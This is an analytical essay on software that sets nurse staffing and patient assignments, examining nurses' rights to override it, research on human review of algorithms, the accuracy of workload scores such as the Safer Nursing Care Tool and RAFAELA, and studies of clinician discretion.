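National Nurses United's *Nurses and Patients' Bill of Rights* (2024) extends this right to software, saying that nurses should be able to override AI decisions when clinically appropriate, "without the threat of discipline or discharge". The union's first reason, given in *A.I.'s impact on nursing and health care*, is that acuity scores depend on nurses updating records in real time, which they can rarely do. A nurse who has spent an hour with a deteriorating patient has had no time to type, so the score may be most out of date for the patient who needs the most care. Signs such as the smell of a patient's breath, the tone of their skin or a change in their manner may never reach the record.

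Many nurses report such gaps. In a survey by the union, reported by OR Manager (2024), half of the nurses said their employers used algorithms to help determine acuity. Of those nurses, 69% said the results did not match their own assessments. The survey shows that nurses' assessments often differ from the software's, but not which are right.

A score that nurses cannot interpret also makes it harder for them to object. Michael Kennedy, an intensive care nurse, describes this in *I'm a neurology ICU nurse. The creep of AI in our hospitals terrifies me*, written with Isobel Cockerell for Coda Story. The system at Kennedy's hospital gave patients seemingly random numbers with no upper limit, instead of rating their needs as low, medium or high. Nurses could no longer use a score to argue that a patient was too sick to share a nurse.

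The other main reason is responsibility. Unlike a program, a registered nurse has a licence that can be taken away. National Nurses United warns that nurses may have to answer for a model's mistakes if hospitals and software companies refuse to accept liability. The argument is that a nurse who will be held responsible for what happens to five patients should be able to say that five is too many.

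#### What Swiss nurses wanted

Four online group discussions in Switzerland give some idea of how staff who have not used AI to schedule shifts feel about these questions. Researchers at Bern University of Applied Sciences held the discussions in May and June 2024 with volunteers, who included nurses, nursing aides, managers and temporary staff from hospitals, nursing homes and home care. Renggli and colleagues published one paper on the discussions and Gerlach and colleagues published another, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

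Renggli and colleagues counted how many of the 21 participants raised each theme.

| Theme | Participants |
|---|---|
| Wanted fairness and participation | 18 (86%) |
| Wanted flexibility and autonomy | 16 (76%) |
| Thought AI could make scheduling fairer and more efficient | 13 (62%) |
| Worried about reliability and losing human oversight | 8 (38%) |

The last figure probably understates support for human control. Gerlach and colleagues report that nurses and managers agreed that people should remain responsible for the schedule, and someone can want a person in charge without worrying that software will prevent it. The 13 hopeful participants and the eight worried ones add up to 21, so the researchers probably put each person in only one group, although a person can easily be both. The counts are approximate, since Gerlach and colleagues give the number of participants as 21 in one place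 and 22 in another.

The comments are more informative than the percentages. Participants hoped that software would decide neutrally and make arguments over shifts less emotional. A hospital nurse thought that if decisions no longer felt personal, they would be easier on whoever had to make them. A home care nurse wanted people to keep "the final say", since a computer can't feel how someone is really doing. Managers talked more about efficiency, and nurses more about rest and family life.

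These participants wanted software to make the first draft and a person to approve it. They also wanted to take part in planning, which neither a central office nor a right of refusal would guarantee. Renggli and colleagues combined fairness and participation in one theme, so some of the 18 people who raised it may not have wanted to help make the rules.

#### Whether people know when to say no

Letting people reject the software's allocations improves them only if people reject the right ones. Ben Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed research on people who use algorithms and concluded that they generally cannot reliably tell which outputs to reject. Police in London accepted too many matches from a facial recognition system, judging them to be correct at three times the true rate. American judges made the opposite mistake,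 often overriding good recommendations to release defendants before trial and so keeping more people in jail. Explaining an algorithm's output did not solve the problem, and sometimes made people trust it more when it was wrong.

Oversight is difficult partly because checking a decision can be harder than making it. Organisations usually adopt software because it does some things better than people, then ask those same people to catch its mistakes. Training reduces but does not eliminate automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output despite evidence against it.

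Supporters of a clinician's veto can answer that nurses are in a better position than judges deciding on bail, who have to guess what a defendant will do months later. A charge nurse who rejects an assignment because a patient is climbing out of bed is reporting something happening now that the software has not recorded. Green also mentions an exception, a child welfare agency in Pennsylvania where staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

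Oversight also depends on how the work is organised, which *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) argues designers have neglected. The paper treats oversight as a job for people with expertise in the subject or training in how AI fails. Green himself thinks oversight is likely to improve somewhat if, for example, people record their own decision before they see the algorithm's. A charge nurse could pick a nurse for a new admission and then compare that choice with the software's, but this would take up much of the time the software was meant to save.

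Nurses may also know that an assignment is wrong and accept it anyway. The New York State Nurses Association calls the right to refuse inalienable, but its position statement describes using that right as a "difficult and risky alternative". In an August 2026 survey of 202 nurses by Black Book Research, only 38% felt safe overriding AI, according to TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI*. A union contract can reduce the risk. The Washington State Nurses Association (2022) tells members that their employers need "just cause" for any discipline and that the union will defend them. Whether a nurse refuses an assignment may therefore depend on protections that nurses negotiated together.

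### Let staff shape the rules, the staffing floor and the choice of software

Green mainly argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. Of the 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents he surveyed, twenty restrict decisions made entirely by machine, fourteen emphasise the discretion of the person using the algorithm, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. Green argues that in all three cases, the promise of a human check makes it easier to adopt an algorithm that people had good reason to distrust. If the check fails, the flawed algorithm is in use and the public believes that someone is keeping it under control.

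Blame for a system's errors also shifts to the people who use it. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system and the city's police chief blamed the investigators. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators did make mistakes, but they had not chosen the system.

The same thing could happen in a hospital. Managers who doubt the workload scores might require charge nurses to approve every assignment, and then feel less need to correct the scores. If an overloaded nurse missed a patient's fall, the record would show that a colleague had clicked "approve". This complicates the argument from licences. Nurses want the power to reject an allocation because they are responsible for the result, but having that formal power makes it easier to hold them responsible for allocations they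 had no time to check.

Green would allow some algorithms under supervision, but he wants institutions to do more before they adopt one. An agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. It could use the algorithm only after a public review had approved it. If an algorithm ignores something essential, the agency should fix it or stop using it instead of relying on staff to compensate.

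His evidence comes mainly from courts, policing and experiments, so it does not show how charge nurses behave. He also designed his remedy for public agencies, which, unlike private hospitals, answer to voters. Unions argue that a private hospital's staff should have a say instead.

#### What staff would decide

The most important decision that a veto doesn't affect is how many nurses work the shift. In the earlier example with six patients, once the confused patient had the correct score, no assignment among three nurses could bring the heaviest load below 8. A fourth nurse would lower it to 6. The charge nurse can't get that result by rejecting assignments, because someone else decides whether to pay for a fourth nurse.

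National Nurses United campaigns for a federal law limiting the number of patients per nurse. *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) traces the union's distrust of software to the early 2000s, when hospitals introduced electronic health records that also helped determine staffing needs. The union accepts that AI could help its members, but it is more critical of the technology than most American unions, many of which ask for a role in introducing it without opposing how employers use it.

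Rules about working time are another example. Renggli and colleagues made their training unit's roster more efficient by reducing each nurse's minimum working days from four a week to two. This means changing only one number in a model, but it would halve the guaranteed income of nurses paid by the shift, who would reasonably expect to negotiate over it.

A late 2026 essay in Social Europe warns that choices about pay, hours and the division of work, which unions have traditionally bargained over, can start to look like technical necessities when an employer buys a program with them built in. The essay argues that telling staff about a system shortly before its installation gives them no real influence, and that their representatives should be able to bargain over whether to introduce it, how to design it and any major change to it, with access to independent experts. Workplaces without a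 union could have joint committees of staff and managers. The employer would remain responsible for the software even if another company supplied it.

TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, also wants stronger protection. In *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*, it cited the OECD's survey of more than 6,000 managers in six countries as evidence that the use of such tools had reached an alarming level. The managers were satisfied with the tools, but this did not reassure TUAC because the same survey found worries about workers' health.

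In *AI Comes for Nursing*, Wells and Park (2026) of the AI Now Institute, an American policy research group, look beyond the software's design to ask who gains power from it. They open with a fictional nurse, Susan, whose story combines the experiences of real nurses. She spends a week looking for someone who can override the schedule and ends up working a shift she had asked not to work. They argue that checking whether a tool meets technical benchmarks is not enough. Software could forecast every admission correctly and still move decisions from the ward to an office that nurses can't reach.

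Wells and Park's evidence shows what can happen, but they acknowledge that they can't tell how common the problems are. According to El Financiero, they held discussion groups with 16 nurses and a workshop with about 60, all members of National Nurses United. HCA dismissed the comments of "16 people affiliated with a union" as an unreasonable way to measure the effects of its software. Wells defends the approach by pointing out that there is little independent research on these tools, but that is a reason to do larger studies as well as small ones.

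Some nurses want a product removed altogether. In December 2026, HCA nurses protesting in Tampa called on the chain to end its contracts with Palantir, the data company that helped it build Timpani (WUSF, *HCA nurses protest at Tampa tech firm*, 2026).

#### An experiment in three German firms

The OECD has tested whether firms must give up some of the productivity gains they hoped for when they involve workers. For *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (2025), Anna Milanez ran a laboratory experiment with workers from three German manufacturing firms. Participants used a simulated system that directed their work, and the experiment altered the system in ways that affected productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and members of the works councils (elected bodies that represent employees) then discussed how the system should be designed.

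They agreed on a design that they judged would keep the productivity gains and improve the workers' jobs. This counts against the idea that any concession to staff must make software less useful. Hartford's experience fits with this in one respect, since the developers changed their first proposal after nurse leaders refused it, and the hospital then used the system.

But the participants judged the results themselves, and nobody ran the agreed design in a working factory for a year to see whether output was maintained. Milanez calls for larger studies in more industries and countries. Social Europe's essay describes the result accurately in its main text, but its list of key points presents the gains as established rather than as a matter of judgement.

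German works councils also have legal rights over some workplace technology, which gives managers a reason to reach agreement with staff that managers in many American hospitals don't have. The experiment tested consultation, which Social Europe considers too weak. It is some evidence for involving staff in software design, but it doesn't show that they need the power to bargain over it.

#### Whether staff would make better rules

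Rules that staff help to make can still be unfair. Experienced nurses may outnumber newcomers on a committee and protect their own claim to the best holidays. A minimum staffing level can also be crude, because it is usually based on the number of patients and not on how sick they are. Nurses criticise software for the same flaw.

Unions can answer that a floor is only a minimum, and that nurses should decide when patients need more. National Nurses United wants acuity to be based on a nurse's own examination of the patient. In the union's magazine, Lucia Hwang describes a contract that gives nurses the final decision on how many hours of care a patient needs, even if the hospital's acuity software, Clairvia, produces a lower figure. The nurses bargained collectively for a right that each of them could then use alone. If a rule is unfair, staff can at least argue about it openly and vote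 to change it, which is difficult when the rule is a weight inside a program they have never seen.

### The facts in dispute

Much of the argument depends on facts, but evidence will not settle all of it. Wells and Park would still object to a perfectly accurate system if it concentrated power in a distant office. A nurse might want the right to refuse an assignment even if the software were usually correct, because the nurse has to live with the result.

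One question is whether workload scores measure the work clinicians do. If they do, a charge nurse's extra knowledge will rarely change the best assignment, and the case for leaving patient assignment to software is much stronger. If the scores regularly fail to account for confused patients, frightened families or late entries in the record, software that balances the scores will still divide the work unevenly.

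Imperfect scores alone would not justify a human check, because people make mistakes too. Someone has to compare the decisions that staff change with the ones they leave alone to find out whether the changes help on average. Green's evidence gives reason to doubt that they do, but very little of it comes from people who can see the patient.

Accounts also conflict on what staff can do now. HCA told El Financiero that nurse leaders at its hospitals can change or cancel Timpani's schedules. A psychiatric nurse in Missouri told Wells and Park that nobody at his facility could. Both may be right if company policy allows changes that staff on his ward can't make in practice.

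All sides say their approach would reduce burnout. KPMG expects fairer schedules and more choice of shifts to help, while National Nurses United wants more nurses. Sharing work equally will do little for a team if everyone on it has too much to do.

Finally, the case for giving staff a say in the rules depends on whether laws and contracts can secure that say. A hospital can consult its nurses and then buy the software it had already chosen. Even the nurses who won the right to make the final decision over Clairvia's scores have to insist on that right for each patient during a shift.

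## Whether workload scores measure the work clinicians do

Hospitals use workload scores to divide patients among the nurses on a shift and to decide how many nurses the shift needs. A score can be good enough for one purpose and not the other. If every patient's score were half what it should be, software would still divide the patients in the same way, but a hospital that set its staffing by those scores would have half the nurses it needed. Errors in individual patients' scores matter more for dividing patients than for staffing, because they partly cancel out across a ward of 24 patients, while a nurse with four patients may have two whose scores are too low.

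### How a score is made

Many workload scores give points for the care a patient needs. *Measuring patient acuity and nursing care needs in South Korea* describes a system for general wards that gives points for 34 nursing activities in 11 areas of care. The total places the patient in one of four groups: mild (1 to 10 points), moderate (11 to 20), severe (21 to 30), and a fourth group for totals above 30. The system therefore puts a patient with 11 points in the same group as one with 20, but in a higher group than one with 10.

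Other systems put a time on each task. *Development of a Data-Based Method for Predicting Nursing Workload* (McMahon, Plate and colleagues, 2025) takes its data from a catalogue of nursing activities that more than 1,000 institutions use in Switzerland, Germany, Austria and Italy. Each activity has a standard time, based on how long an experienced nurse would usually take, and nurses can overwrite most of these times.

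The standard times used in workload scores hide a lot of variation. *Nursing workload, nurse staffing methodologies and tools* (Griffiths, Saville and colleagues, 2020), a review of research on staffing tools, cites Belgian measurements of how long it takes to settle a bedridden patient. The middle half of the observations ranged from 5 minutes to almost 26. A score based on a standard time would be far too low for a nurse whose patients all take 26 minutes.

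Scores based on points or task times can include the work of supporting a distressed family, but only within limits. RAFAELA, a Finnish system, rates patients from 1 to 4 in each of six areas, one of which combines emotional support with teaching and follow-up care. Supporting a distressed family can therefore add at most 3 points to a patient's score, however long the nurse spends with them.

Work that isn't for a particular patient is harder to include in workload scores. If a nurse teaches a new colleague or walks to another unit for a missing drug, no patient's score goes up. Many systems add a fixed percentage for work away from the bedside, so a compact ward gets the same allowance as one with long corridors.

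Admissions and discharges cause a similar problem, because a score describes the patients in the beds at one moment. If one patient leaves a bed at noon and another fills it at two, the bed may count only once, although the nurse has done the paperwork for both patients. Griffiths and colleagues cite an American study that compared wards' nursing hours with the targets set by a commercial scoring system. Patients' risk of death rose by 2% with each shift they spent on a ward at least eight nursing hours below its target. The risk also rose when patients were on a ward during shifts with unusually many arrivals and departures, possibly because the system left out the work these caused.

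Scores based on diagnoses and treatments save nurses from filling in another form, since the hospital already records both. But *Tool for Nursing Acuity Measurement*, a Swedish study from January 2026, points out that patients with the same condition on the same ward can need different amounts of care. A pneumonia diagnosis would not distinguish the confused patient in the earlier six-patient example from a calm one.

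The newest scores come from models trained on electronic records. These models link information such as age, diagnoses and recent transfers to a measure of workload, which may be the time nurses recorded or the category they chose for each patient. The models can update their estimates without another assessment by nurses, but their information is only as current as nurses' record-keeping. They also have no direct information about a family's distress unless someone enters it.

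### Different answers for the same patients

Nobody has a perfect measure of nursing work to compare these scores with. A review by Griffiths and colleagues concludes that nurses' professional judgement is still the nearest thing to one. It also describes a study that applied five scoring systems to the same 256 patients. The results correlated strongly, but the average recommendation ranged from 6.65 to 11.18 hours of nursing per patient per day. For a full ward of 24 beds, the lowest average equals about 13 twelve-hour shifts a day and the highest about 22.

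The strong correlation is encouraging for patient assignment, because the systems ranked patients' care needs in broadly the same order. But the range is a serious problem for staffing, because a hospital could cut its estimated need for nurses by more than a third just by switching from the highest-scoring system to the lowest.

Systems that count more kinds of work tend to produce higher estimates. In one comparison in the review, a new system with extra categories of care and revised timings gave an estimate twice as high as a simpler system's. The old system may have missed half the work, or the new one may have exaggerated it, and comparing the two scores can't show which.

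A hospital buying a "validated" tool should ask what the developers tested. *Strategic Optimization of Nurse-Patient Ratios Across Units and Shifts* (October 2026) used a form with ten yes-or-no items, each worth one point. Seven experts judged the items relevant, and a statistical test showed that they were consistent with one another. Both results are useful, but a form could pass both tests and still give the same score to a patient who needs two hours of care and one who needs five. Observers also watched nursing activities, and the researchers used the results to estimate the average nursing time for each group of patients, which is closer to what a manager needs to know.

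### The Safer Nursing Care Tool

About 80% of acute hospitals in England use the Safer Nursing Care Tool. A nurse puts each patient into one of five levels, from stable patients with ordinary needs to those who need support for several organs. Each level has a multiplier, the number of full-time staff a hospital must employ to care for one such patient around the clock, allowing for leave and sickness. The number of staff a ward needs is the sum of its patients' multipliers. The developers based the multipliers on observations of 40,000 episodes of care.

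*Performance of the Safer Nursing Care Tool to measure nurse staffing requirements* (Griffiths, Saville and colleagues, 2020) reports the first independent evaluation of the tool. The researchers followed 81 medical and surgical wards in four hospital trusts throughout 2017. At least twice a day, the nurse in charge rated the patients and answered three questions about the previous shift: whether there had been enough staff for good care, whether a shortage had left necessary care undone, and whether it had made staff miss their breaks. Using more than 22,000 days of ward data, the researchers compared these answers with the gap between the number of staff on duty and the number the tool recommended.

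The score tracked nurses' judgement. For each hour of registered nursing per patient per day that a ward fell below the tool's figure, the odds that the nurse in charge reported enough staff were 11% lower, and the odds that care was left undone were 14% higher.

These effects are small in absolute terms. Nurses reported enough staff on 78% of shifts on average, and an 11% fall in the odds lowers that share only to about 76%. On a full 24-bed ward, this drop goes with a shortfall of 24 nursing hours a day, or two twelve-hour shifts. Griffiths and colleagues note that mistakes in the ratings may have weakened the measured link between the scores and the nurses' judgements. But the same nurses supplied both, which could have made the two agree more than they should.

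The study found no threshold at which staffing became adequate. If the tool's figure marked one, adding nurses beyond it should have made little difference, but nurses' ratings of staffing kept improving at about the same rate. The odds of nurses reporting enough staff were also 46% lower on surgical wards than on medical or mixed wards with the same shortfall. The researchers suggest that work such as arranging transport and escorting patients to operations may explain this. Nurses also seemed less likely to report enough staff on wards with more single rooms and more arrivals and departures, but those results were too uncertain to rule out chance.

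Even a good score can mislead if a hospital samples too few days. The tool's handbook recommends using at least 20 days of ratings to decide how many nurses a ward should employ. With 20 days, the margin of error on an average ward was about one and a half full-time posts either way.

The tool is even less suited to dividing patients among nurses, a use its developers did not design it for. In data from another English hospital, nurses placed 59% of patients on general and high-care wards in the same level, which is for stable patients who depend heavily on nursing. When most patients have the same score, balancing scores among nurses is close to giving each nurse the same number of patients.

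### RAFAELA

RAFAELA uses nurses' judgement to set the target itself. *Nurses' Experiences of Nonpatient Factors That Affect Nursing Workload* (Fagerström and Vainikainen, 2014) describes how nurses score every patient daily in the six areas, giving each patient between 6 and 24 points. If a ward's patients have 240 points in total and ten nurses cared for them that day, the workload is 24 points per nurse.

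To find out whether 24 is too many, the ward runs a calibration for four to six weeks. At the end of each shift, every nurse rates how well staffing matched the patients' needs on a scale from −3 to +3, where zero means a good balance. A regression then fits a straight line through the daily averages:

average rating = a + b × (points per nurse)

The ward's optimum is the number of points at which the line gives a rating of zero, which is −a/b. Suppose positive ratings mean too much work and an imaginary ward's line is −5 + 0.2 × points. Its optimum is then 25 points per nurse. Under RAFAELA, workloads within 15% of the optimum count as acceptable, so this ward's range is about 21 to 29. If the ward has 240 points and ten nurses, its workload is within the range with one nurse off sick (26.7 points each) but above it with two off (30 each).

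Calibrating each ward separately lets the system account for some things that patients' scores leave out. If long corridors tire nurses, the nurses will give worse ratings at the same number of points, and the ward's optimum will be lower. But the optimum is based on an average, so it doesn't account for a day when all the new admissions are at the far end of the corridor.

The Finnish study *Are nurses' assessments of their workload affected by non-patient factors?* tested how closely the points followed nurses' ratings on 22 wards. On the median ward, points per nurse explained 45% of the variation in the ratings. Adding answers about factors such as staffing, mental stress and cooperation with other units raised this to 55%. Patients' needs therefore mattered most of the factors measured, but much of the variation in nurses' ratings came from something else or from chance. The extra questions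 may have explained less than they could have, because nurses answered them in only 26% of the 4,870 questionnaires.

Nurses' written comments show some of what the points miss. Fagerström and Vainikainen analysed 1,351 comments from 11 hospitals, including 148 about telephone calls, 68 about computer problems and 47 about introducing new staff. One nurse was the only person on a night shift who could give intravenous injections, so had to handle every patient's medication. Students could add to the work or reduce it, sometimes on the same shift. Another nurse reported a lighter workload when Finland won the ice hockey world championship, so the ratings reflect nurses' moods as well as their work.

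The points also don't reflect differences in nurses' experience. Lillehol, Lønning and Andersen (2017), in *Exploring nurse managers’ perception of using the RAFAELA system*, interviewed 12 managers at a Norwegian hospital, who found the reports useful for budgets and daily staffing but noted that the system counted a newly qualified nurse the same as one with many years of experience. A ward with three new graduates could look well staffed in the report while its senior nurses spent the day helping them.

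RAFAELA's optimum may be too low a standard. The review by Griffiths and colleagues describes Finnish research in which patients were more likely to die when nurses' workload was above the optimum, as a good measure should show, but less likely to die when it was below. Nurses who have worked on short-staffed wards for years may rate an ordinary bad day as balanced. In one of these studies, RAFAELA's measure was not clearly better than the number of patients per nurse, which is disappointing given that nurses have to score every patient every day to use it. But this result concerns patient outcomes, so it doesn't show that headcounts divide work among nurses as well as RAFAELA does.

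### Models trained on electronic records

In *Estimating Nurse Workload Using a Predictive Model From Routine Hospital Data*, Meredith, Saville and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce the Safer Nursing Care Tool's scores without asking nurses to rate patients. They estimate that rating a 30-bed ward three times a day can take a senior nurse up to half an hour, plus time for data entry. Their model used information such as patients' ages, diagnoses, transfers and vital signs on admission to an English hospital. On 11,592 ward assessments not used in training, its estimates were off by an average of 4.9%.

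That figure is good, but the test was fairly easy. Most wards had similar scores. Half of the assessments fell between 1.51 and 1.73 staff per patient, so guessing the middle value, 1.65, every time would have come within 0.14 of the actual score in half of all cases. The test assessments also came from the same wards and years as the training data. The researchers had already removed two wards where the model fitted badly, including a surgical high-care unit where its estimates were too low.

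The model tended to underestimate the workload on the busiest wards. It used vital signs only from admission, so it could not detect that a patient had become much sicker on the third day. A hospital that relied on its estimates without checking them would be most likely to have too few nurses on the wards with the sickest patients.

Meredith and colleagues argue that an automated score would be objective and remove a source of bias. I doubt it would remove much, because the model was trained on nurses' own ratings. The researchers suspect that some nurses put patients in a higher level to help their ward get more staff, and a model trained on inflated ratings will reproduce some of the inflation.

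The average error for a whole ward is also a poor guide to the error for individual patients. *Nursing workload*, a Brazilian study from 2024, used a program to sort patients into categories of care from their electronic records. According to Meredith and colleagues, the program chose the same category as the existing scoring tool for 72% of patients. If the mismatches were independent, the program and the tool would agree on all the patients of a nurse with four only about 27% of the time.

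McMahon and colleagues in Zurich used 11.2 million recorded nursing activities from eight wards to predict the workload of each shift 72 hours ahead. Their best model was off by an average of 259 minutes per shift, compared with 345 minutes for assuming that the workload would stay the same. The model relied heavily on past averages, which is understandable because on most of the wards around half the patients or more would have left within those three days.

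The model predicted ordinary shifts much better than busy ones. In 2021, the workload rose by at least six hours, roughly one nurse's work, on 1,646 shifts. The model predicted 403 of these increases, about a quarter. When it predicted an increase, it was right three times out of four. A manager could reasonably call in another nurse after a warning, but the lack of a warning is not a good reason to send a nurse home.

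There is less research on doctors' workload. *Cumulative Weighted-Average Acuity Level* (October 2026) proposes a running score for emergency doctors, but its data from both hospitals came from the shifts of one doctor, the paper's corresponding author.

### What it means when nurses disagree

More than 2,300 members of National Nurses United responded to a survey the union ran between January 18 and March 4, 2024. Half of them reported that their employers used acuity software, and 69% of that half said its results did not match their own assessments. That is about 800 people, or roughly a third of everyone who responded.

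The union was campaigning against hospitals' use of AI at the time, and nurses with bad experiences may have been more likely to reply. The percentage also doesn't show how often the scores were wrong. A nurse who disagreed with the software about one patient a month could give the same answer as one who disagreed about every patient.

When a nurse disagrees with the software's workload score, the score may have left something out. The union says that the software omits many of the emotional and educational needs of patients and their families, and a nurse at the bedside is well placed to notice those. The score may also have been right at 7 a.m. but out of date by 10. Or the nurse may be judging something different from what the software measures. McMahon and colleagues point out that two tasks can take equally long but differ greatly in difficulty, so a nurse may be right that a patient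 is exhausting even when the software's time estimate is accurate.

Nurses can also be wrong, because each knows their own patients well but may not know how much work a colleague has, and a ward may gain staff by rating its patients as needing more care. When nurses and software disagree about a patient, comparing both with an independent measurement would help. In *Nursing Workload and Optimal Staffing in Medical and Surgical Wards* (August 2026), observers timed what nurses did, including work away from patients, and noted interruptions and tasks done at the same time. Few hospitals could afford to do this every day, but a few weeks of it would test a score's accuracy better than another opinion survey.

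Asking nurses about particular patients is a cheaper check. UCLA Health's *Nurses’ feedback drives evolution of workload acuity tool* describes how its nurses rank their patients from most to least difficult so that the hospital can compare the rankings with its software's scores. The hospital has collected 15,000 of these surveys since introducing the tool in 2021. Rankings are well suited to checking patient assignments because they show whether the software has rated the wrong patient most difficult, though they can't show whether every nurse has too much to do.

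### How coping hides a shortage

Even perfect timing would record only the work that nurses did, which may be less than their patients needed. Suppose a nurse on a 12-hour shift has five patients who together need 12.5 hours of care. A half-hour break would leave 11.5 hours for it. The nurse skips the break, hurries through a conversation with a patient's daughter, leaves out another patient's planned walk, and doesn't record some of the work.

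| | Hours |
|---|---|
| Care the patients needed | 12.5 |
| Care the nurse gave | 12 |
| Care in the record | 11.25 |
| Time available with a break | 11.5 |

According to the record, the assignment was feasible with 15 minutes to spare. An assignment looks more reasonable in such records when the nurse copes well with it. A model trained on them would predict 11.25 hours for the next five similar patients, and software that used the prediction would again assign all five to one nurse.

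The error can also grow. Cathy Kennedy, a nurse and vice president of National Nurses United, describes a "vicious cycle" in which low scores leave a unit short of nurses, who then have no time to update the records. The outdated records may then lower the next scores further.

McMahon and colleagues acknowledge that heavy workloads are one reason nurses' records are incomplete, and that their model predicts recorded work rather than the work patients require. They did not measure the difference between the two. The model also did not account for how many nurses were on duty, so it could not distinguish a quiet shift from an understaffed one on which nurses had done only the essentials.

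The English ward study suggests that ordinary records could miss many shortages. Nurses in charge said that 22% of shifts did not have enough staff for good care, but they reported care left undone on 5% of shifts and missed breaks on 5%. At least 12% of shifts were therefore short of staff with neither problem reported. Staff may have worked faster or done each task less thoroughly, although the study did not measure this.

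Scores based on patients' needs are less likely than scores based on completed tasks to miss care that staff had no time to give. A nurse can rate a patient as highly dependent even when nobody had time to help them walk. The Safer Nursing Care Tool's developers took their timings only from wards that met a set standard of care, which should exclude the worst shortages. RAFAELA lets nurses report that they had too much to do, but nurses who have skipped lunch for years may no longer see that as a sign of a bad shift.

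Hospitals that train models on completed work could record unmet need separately. McMahon and colleagues suggest accounting for the number of nurses and predicting workload at different staffing levels. A hospital could also ask the three questions from the English study after each shift, and avoid treating a shift with missed breaks or unfinished care as adequately staffed. Nurses in that study answered the questions on at least 85% of possible occasions. The answers would still need checking, because faulty training had led staff on several wards to record yes and no the wrong way round.

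## Whether human review improves automated operational decisions

People have reason to check software that uses inaccurate workload scores, but reviewers also make some good decisions worse. Suppose software assigns 100 patients to nurses and makes 10 mistakes. A charge nurse reviews every assignment, fixes 6 of the mistakes and replaces 9 of the 90 good assignments with worse ones. The nurse has left 4 of the original mistakes and added 9, so the total rises from 10 to 13.

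This charge nurse is a fairly good reviewer, who catches most of the mistakes and leaves nine good assignments in ten alone. But good assignments outnumber bad ones by nine to one, so even a low rate of needless changes does a lot of damage. Let e be the share of assignments that the software gets wrong, c the share of those mistakes that the reviewer corrects, and s the share of good assignments that the reviewer spoils. Review reduces the number of mistakes only if

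e × c > (1 − e) × s

In the example, the left side is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 and the right side is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The table shows how the same reviewer would do with better and worse software.

| Software's mistakes per 100 | Mistakes fixed | New mistakes | Total after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 9.5 | 11.5 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 13 |
| 20 | 12 | 8 | 16 |
| 30 | 18 | 7 | 19 |

With this reviewer, checking every assignment reduces mistakes only if the software gets more than one in seven wrong. A hospital that improves its software should therefore reconsider its review, because checking every assignment may then cause more mistakes than it corrects.

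A simpler test for a hospital that records overrides is whether more than half of them are improvements. In the example, only 6 of 15 are. This test treats all mistakes as equally serious, but giving a new graduate a patient beyond their experience is worse than dividing the work slightly unevenly. If each mistake the charge nurse fixed would have done three times as much harm as each new one, the review prevented 18 units of harm and caused 9, so it was worth doing even though the number of mistakes rose. At a minute per assignment, 100 reviews also take an hour and 40 minutes of a nurse's shift.

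Someone would have to judge the assignments independently of both the software and the charge nurse to get these numbers for a real ward. The basic records may also be missing, as at Sheba, where nobody could separate the chief residents' edits from the software's work. Much of the research is instead about people who depart from a set order of work or a recommended price, and it measures speed or profit, which are easier to measure than the quality of an assignment.

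### Doctors who choose their next scan or patient

The largest hospital study of this kind, *Discretionary Task Ordering* (Ibanez and colleagues, 2018), analysed 2.4 million readings of medical scans by radiologists. The radiologists had a queue of scans but could read them in a different order. They tended to group similar scans together and to start with those they expected to finish fastest, and both habits made them less productive.

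Health Imaging, relaying a Forbes account of a study, reports that doctors' departures from the queue order lengthened the time they took to read scans by 13%, and that avoiding them could have saved 2,494 hours a year. Scans reached the doctors' queues at random, so the researchers could separate the effect of reordering from other possible explanations, such as slow doctors reordering more or people reordering more on difficult afternoons.

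Doctors read scans faster when similar ones happened to arrive together, but when they looked for similar scans themselves, they lost more time searching and choosing than they gained from the repetition. Experienced doctors departed from the queue more often but lost less time by doing so. The study measured productivity, so it doesn't show whether some of those departures were good for patients. For example, a radiologist may be right to take a scan out of turn when a colleague calls about a worried family, even if doing so loses time.

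People can also use discretion for their own benefit. Quiroga and colleagues examined more than 2.1 million scans that 115 remote radiologists read for 62 hospitals between 2014 and 2017, according to Radiology Business' *Remote radiologists prioritize financial gain when choosing reads* (2023). The radiologists chose scans from a shared pool and typically earned a fee for each one. They picked up low-priority scans sooner when the fee was high relative to the work, and higher-priority scans then waited longer. The researchers stressed that the doctors did not push medically urgent cases aside. The delays mostly affected scans that mattered for running the hospital, such as those that patients needed before they could go home.

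Some charge nurses look after patients of their own during the shift, so they have an interest in who gets the next admission, whether or not they act on it.

#### What colleagues know about one another

Discretion did much better in an emergency department that the economist David Chan studied in *Teamwork and Moral Hazard among Emergency Department Physicians* (2014). Two doctors at a time shared an area called a pod. In one pod, a triage nurse originally assigned each patient to a doctor. Later, the nurse sent patients to the pod and the two doctors decided who would take each one. A second pod had worked that way all along, and the same doctors worked in both, so Chan could compare the change in the first pod with what happened in the second over the same six years.

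In a study of emergency room doctors, patients' stays were 11–15% shorter when the doctors divided the work themselves. Stanford Health Policy's *Increasing efficiency in the ER though teamwork among physicians*, a summary of the version published in 2016, reports that the study covered 380,699 patients and that clinical outcomes and the number of tests were about the same either way.

Chan attributes nearly all of the difference to "foot-dragging". A doctor who discharges a patient looks free to take another, so there is a temptation to keep a patient who could already leave. In Chan's model, a doctor with a light workload prolongs the stay by

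delay = K × (π − ½) ÷ (2 × G)

Here K is how much the doctor wants to avoid another patient, G is the difference in time between a demanding case and an easy one, and π is the probability that the triage nurse sends the next patient to the doctor who appears less busy. If the nurse chooses at random, π is ½ and the delay is zero, because looking busy gains the doctor nothing. If the nurse always picks the doctor with fewer patients, π is 1 and the delay is longest. The nurse does best with π between ½ and 1, sometimes giving a patient to the doctor who looks busier.

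The data fit this explanation. When the triage nurse assigned patients, stays grew longer as the waiting room filled, even after accounting for the work that reached the pod. This did not happen when the doctors divided the patients themselves. Having a colleague in the same pod also reduced stalling when the nurse made the assignments, although that colleague had no say in them. Two doctors in one room can tell who is really busy, and most people don't want a colleague to see them stalling.

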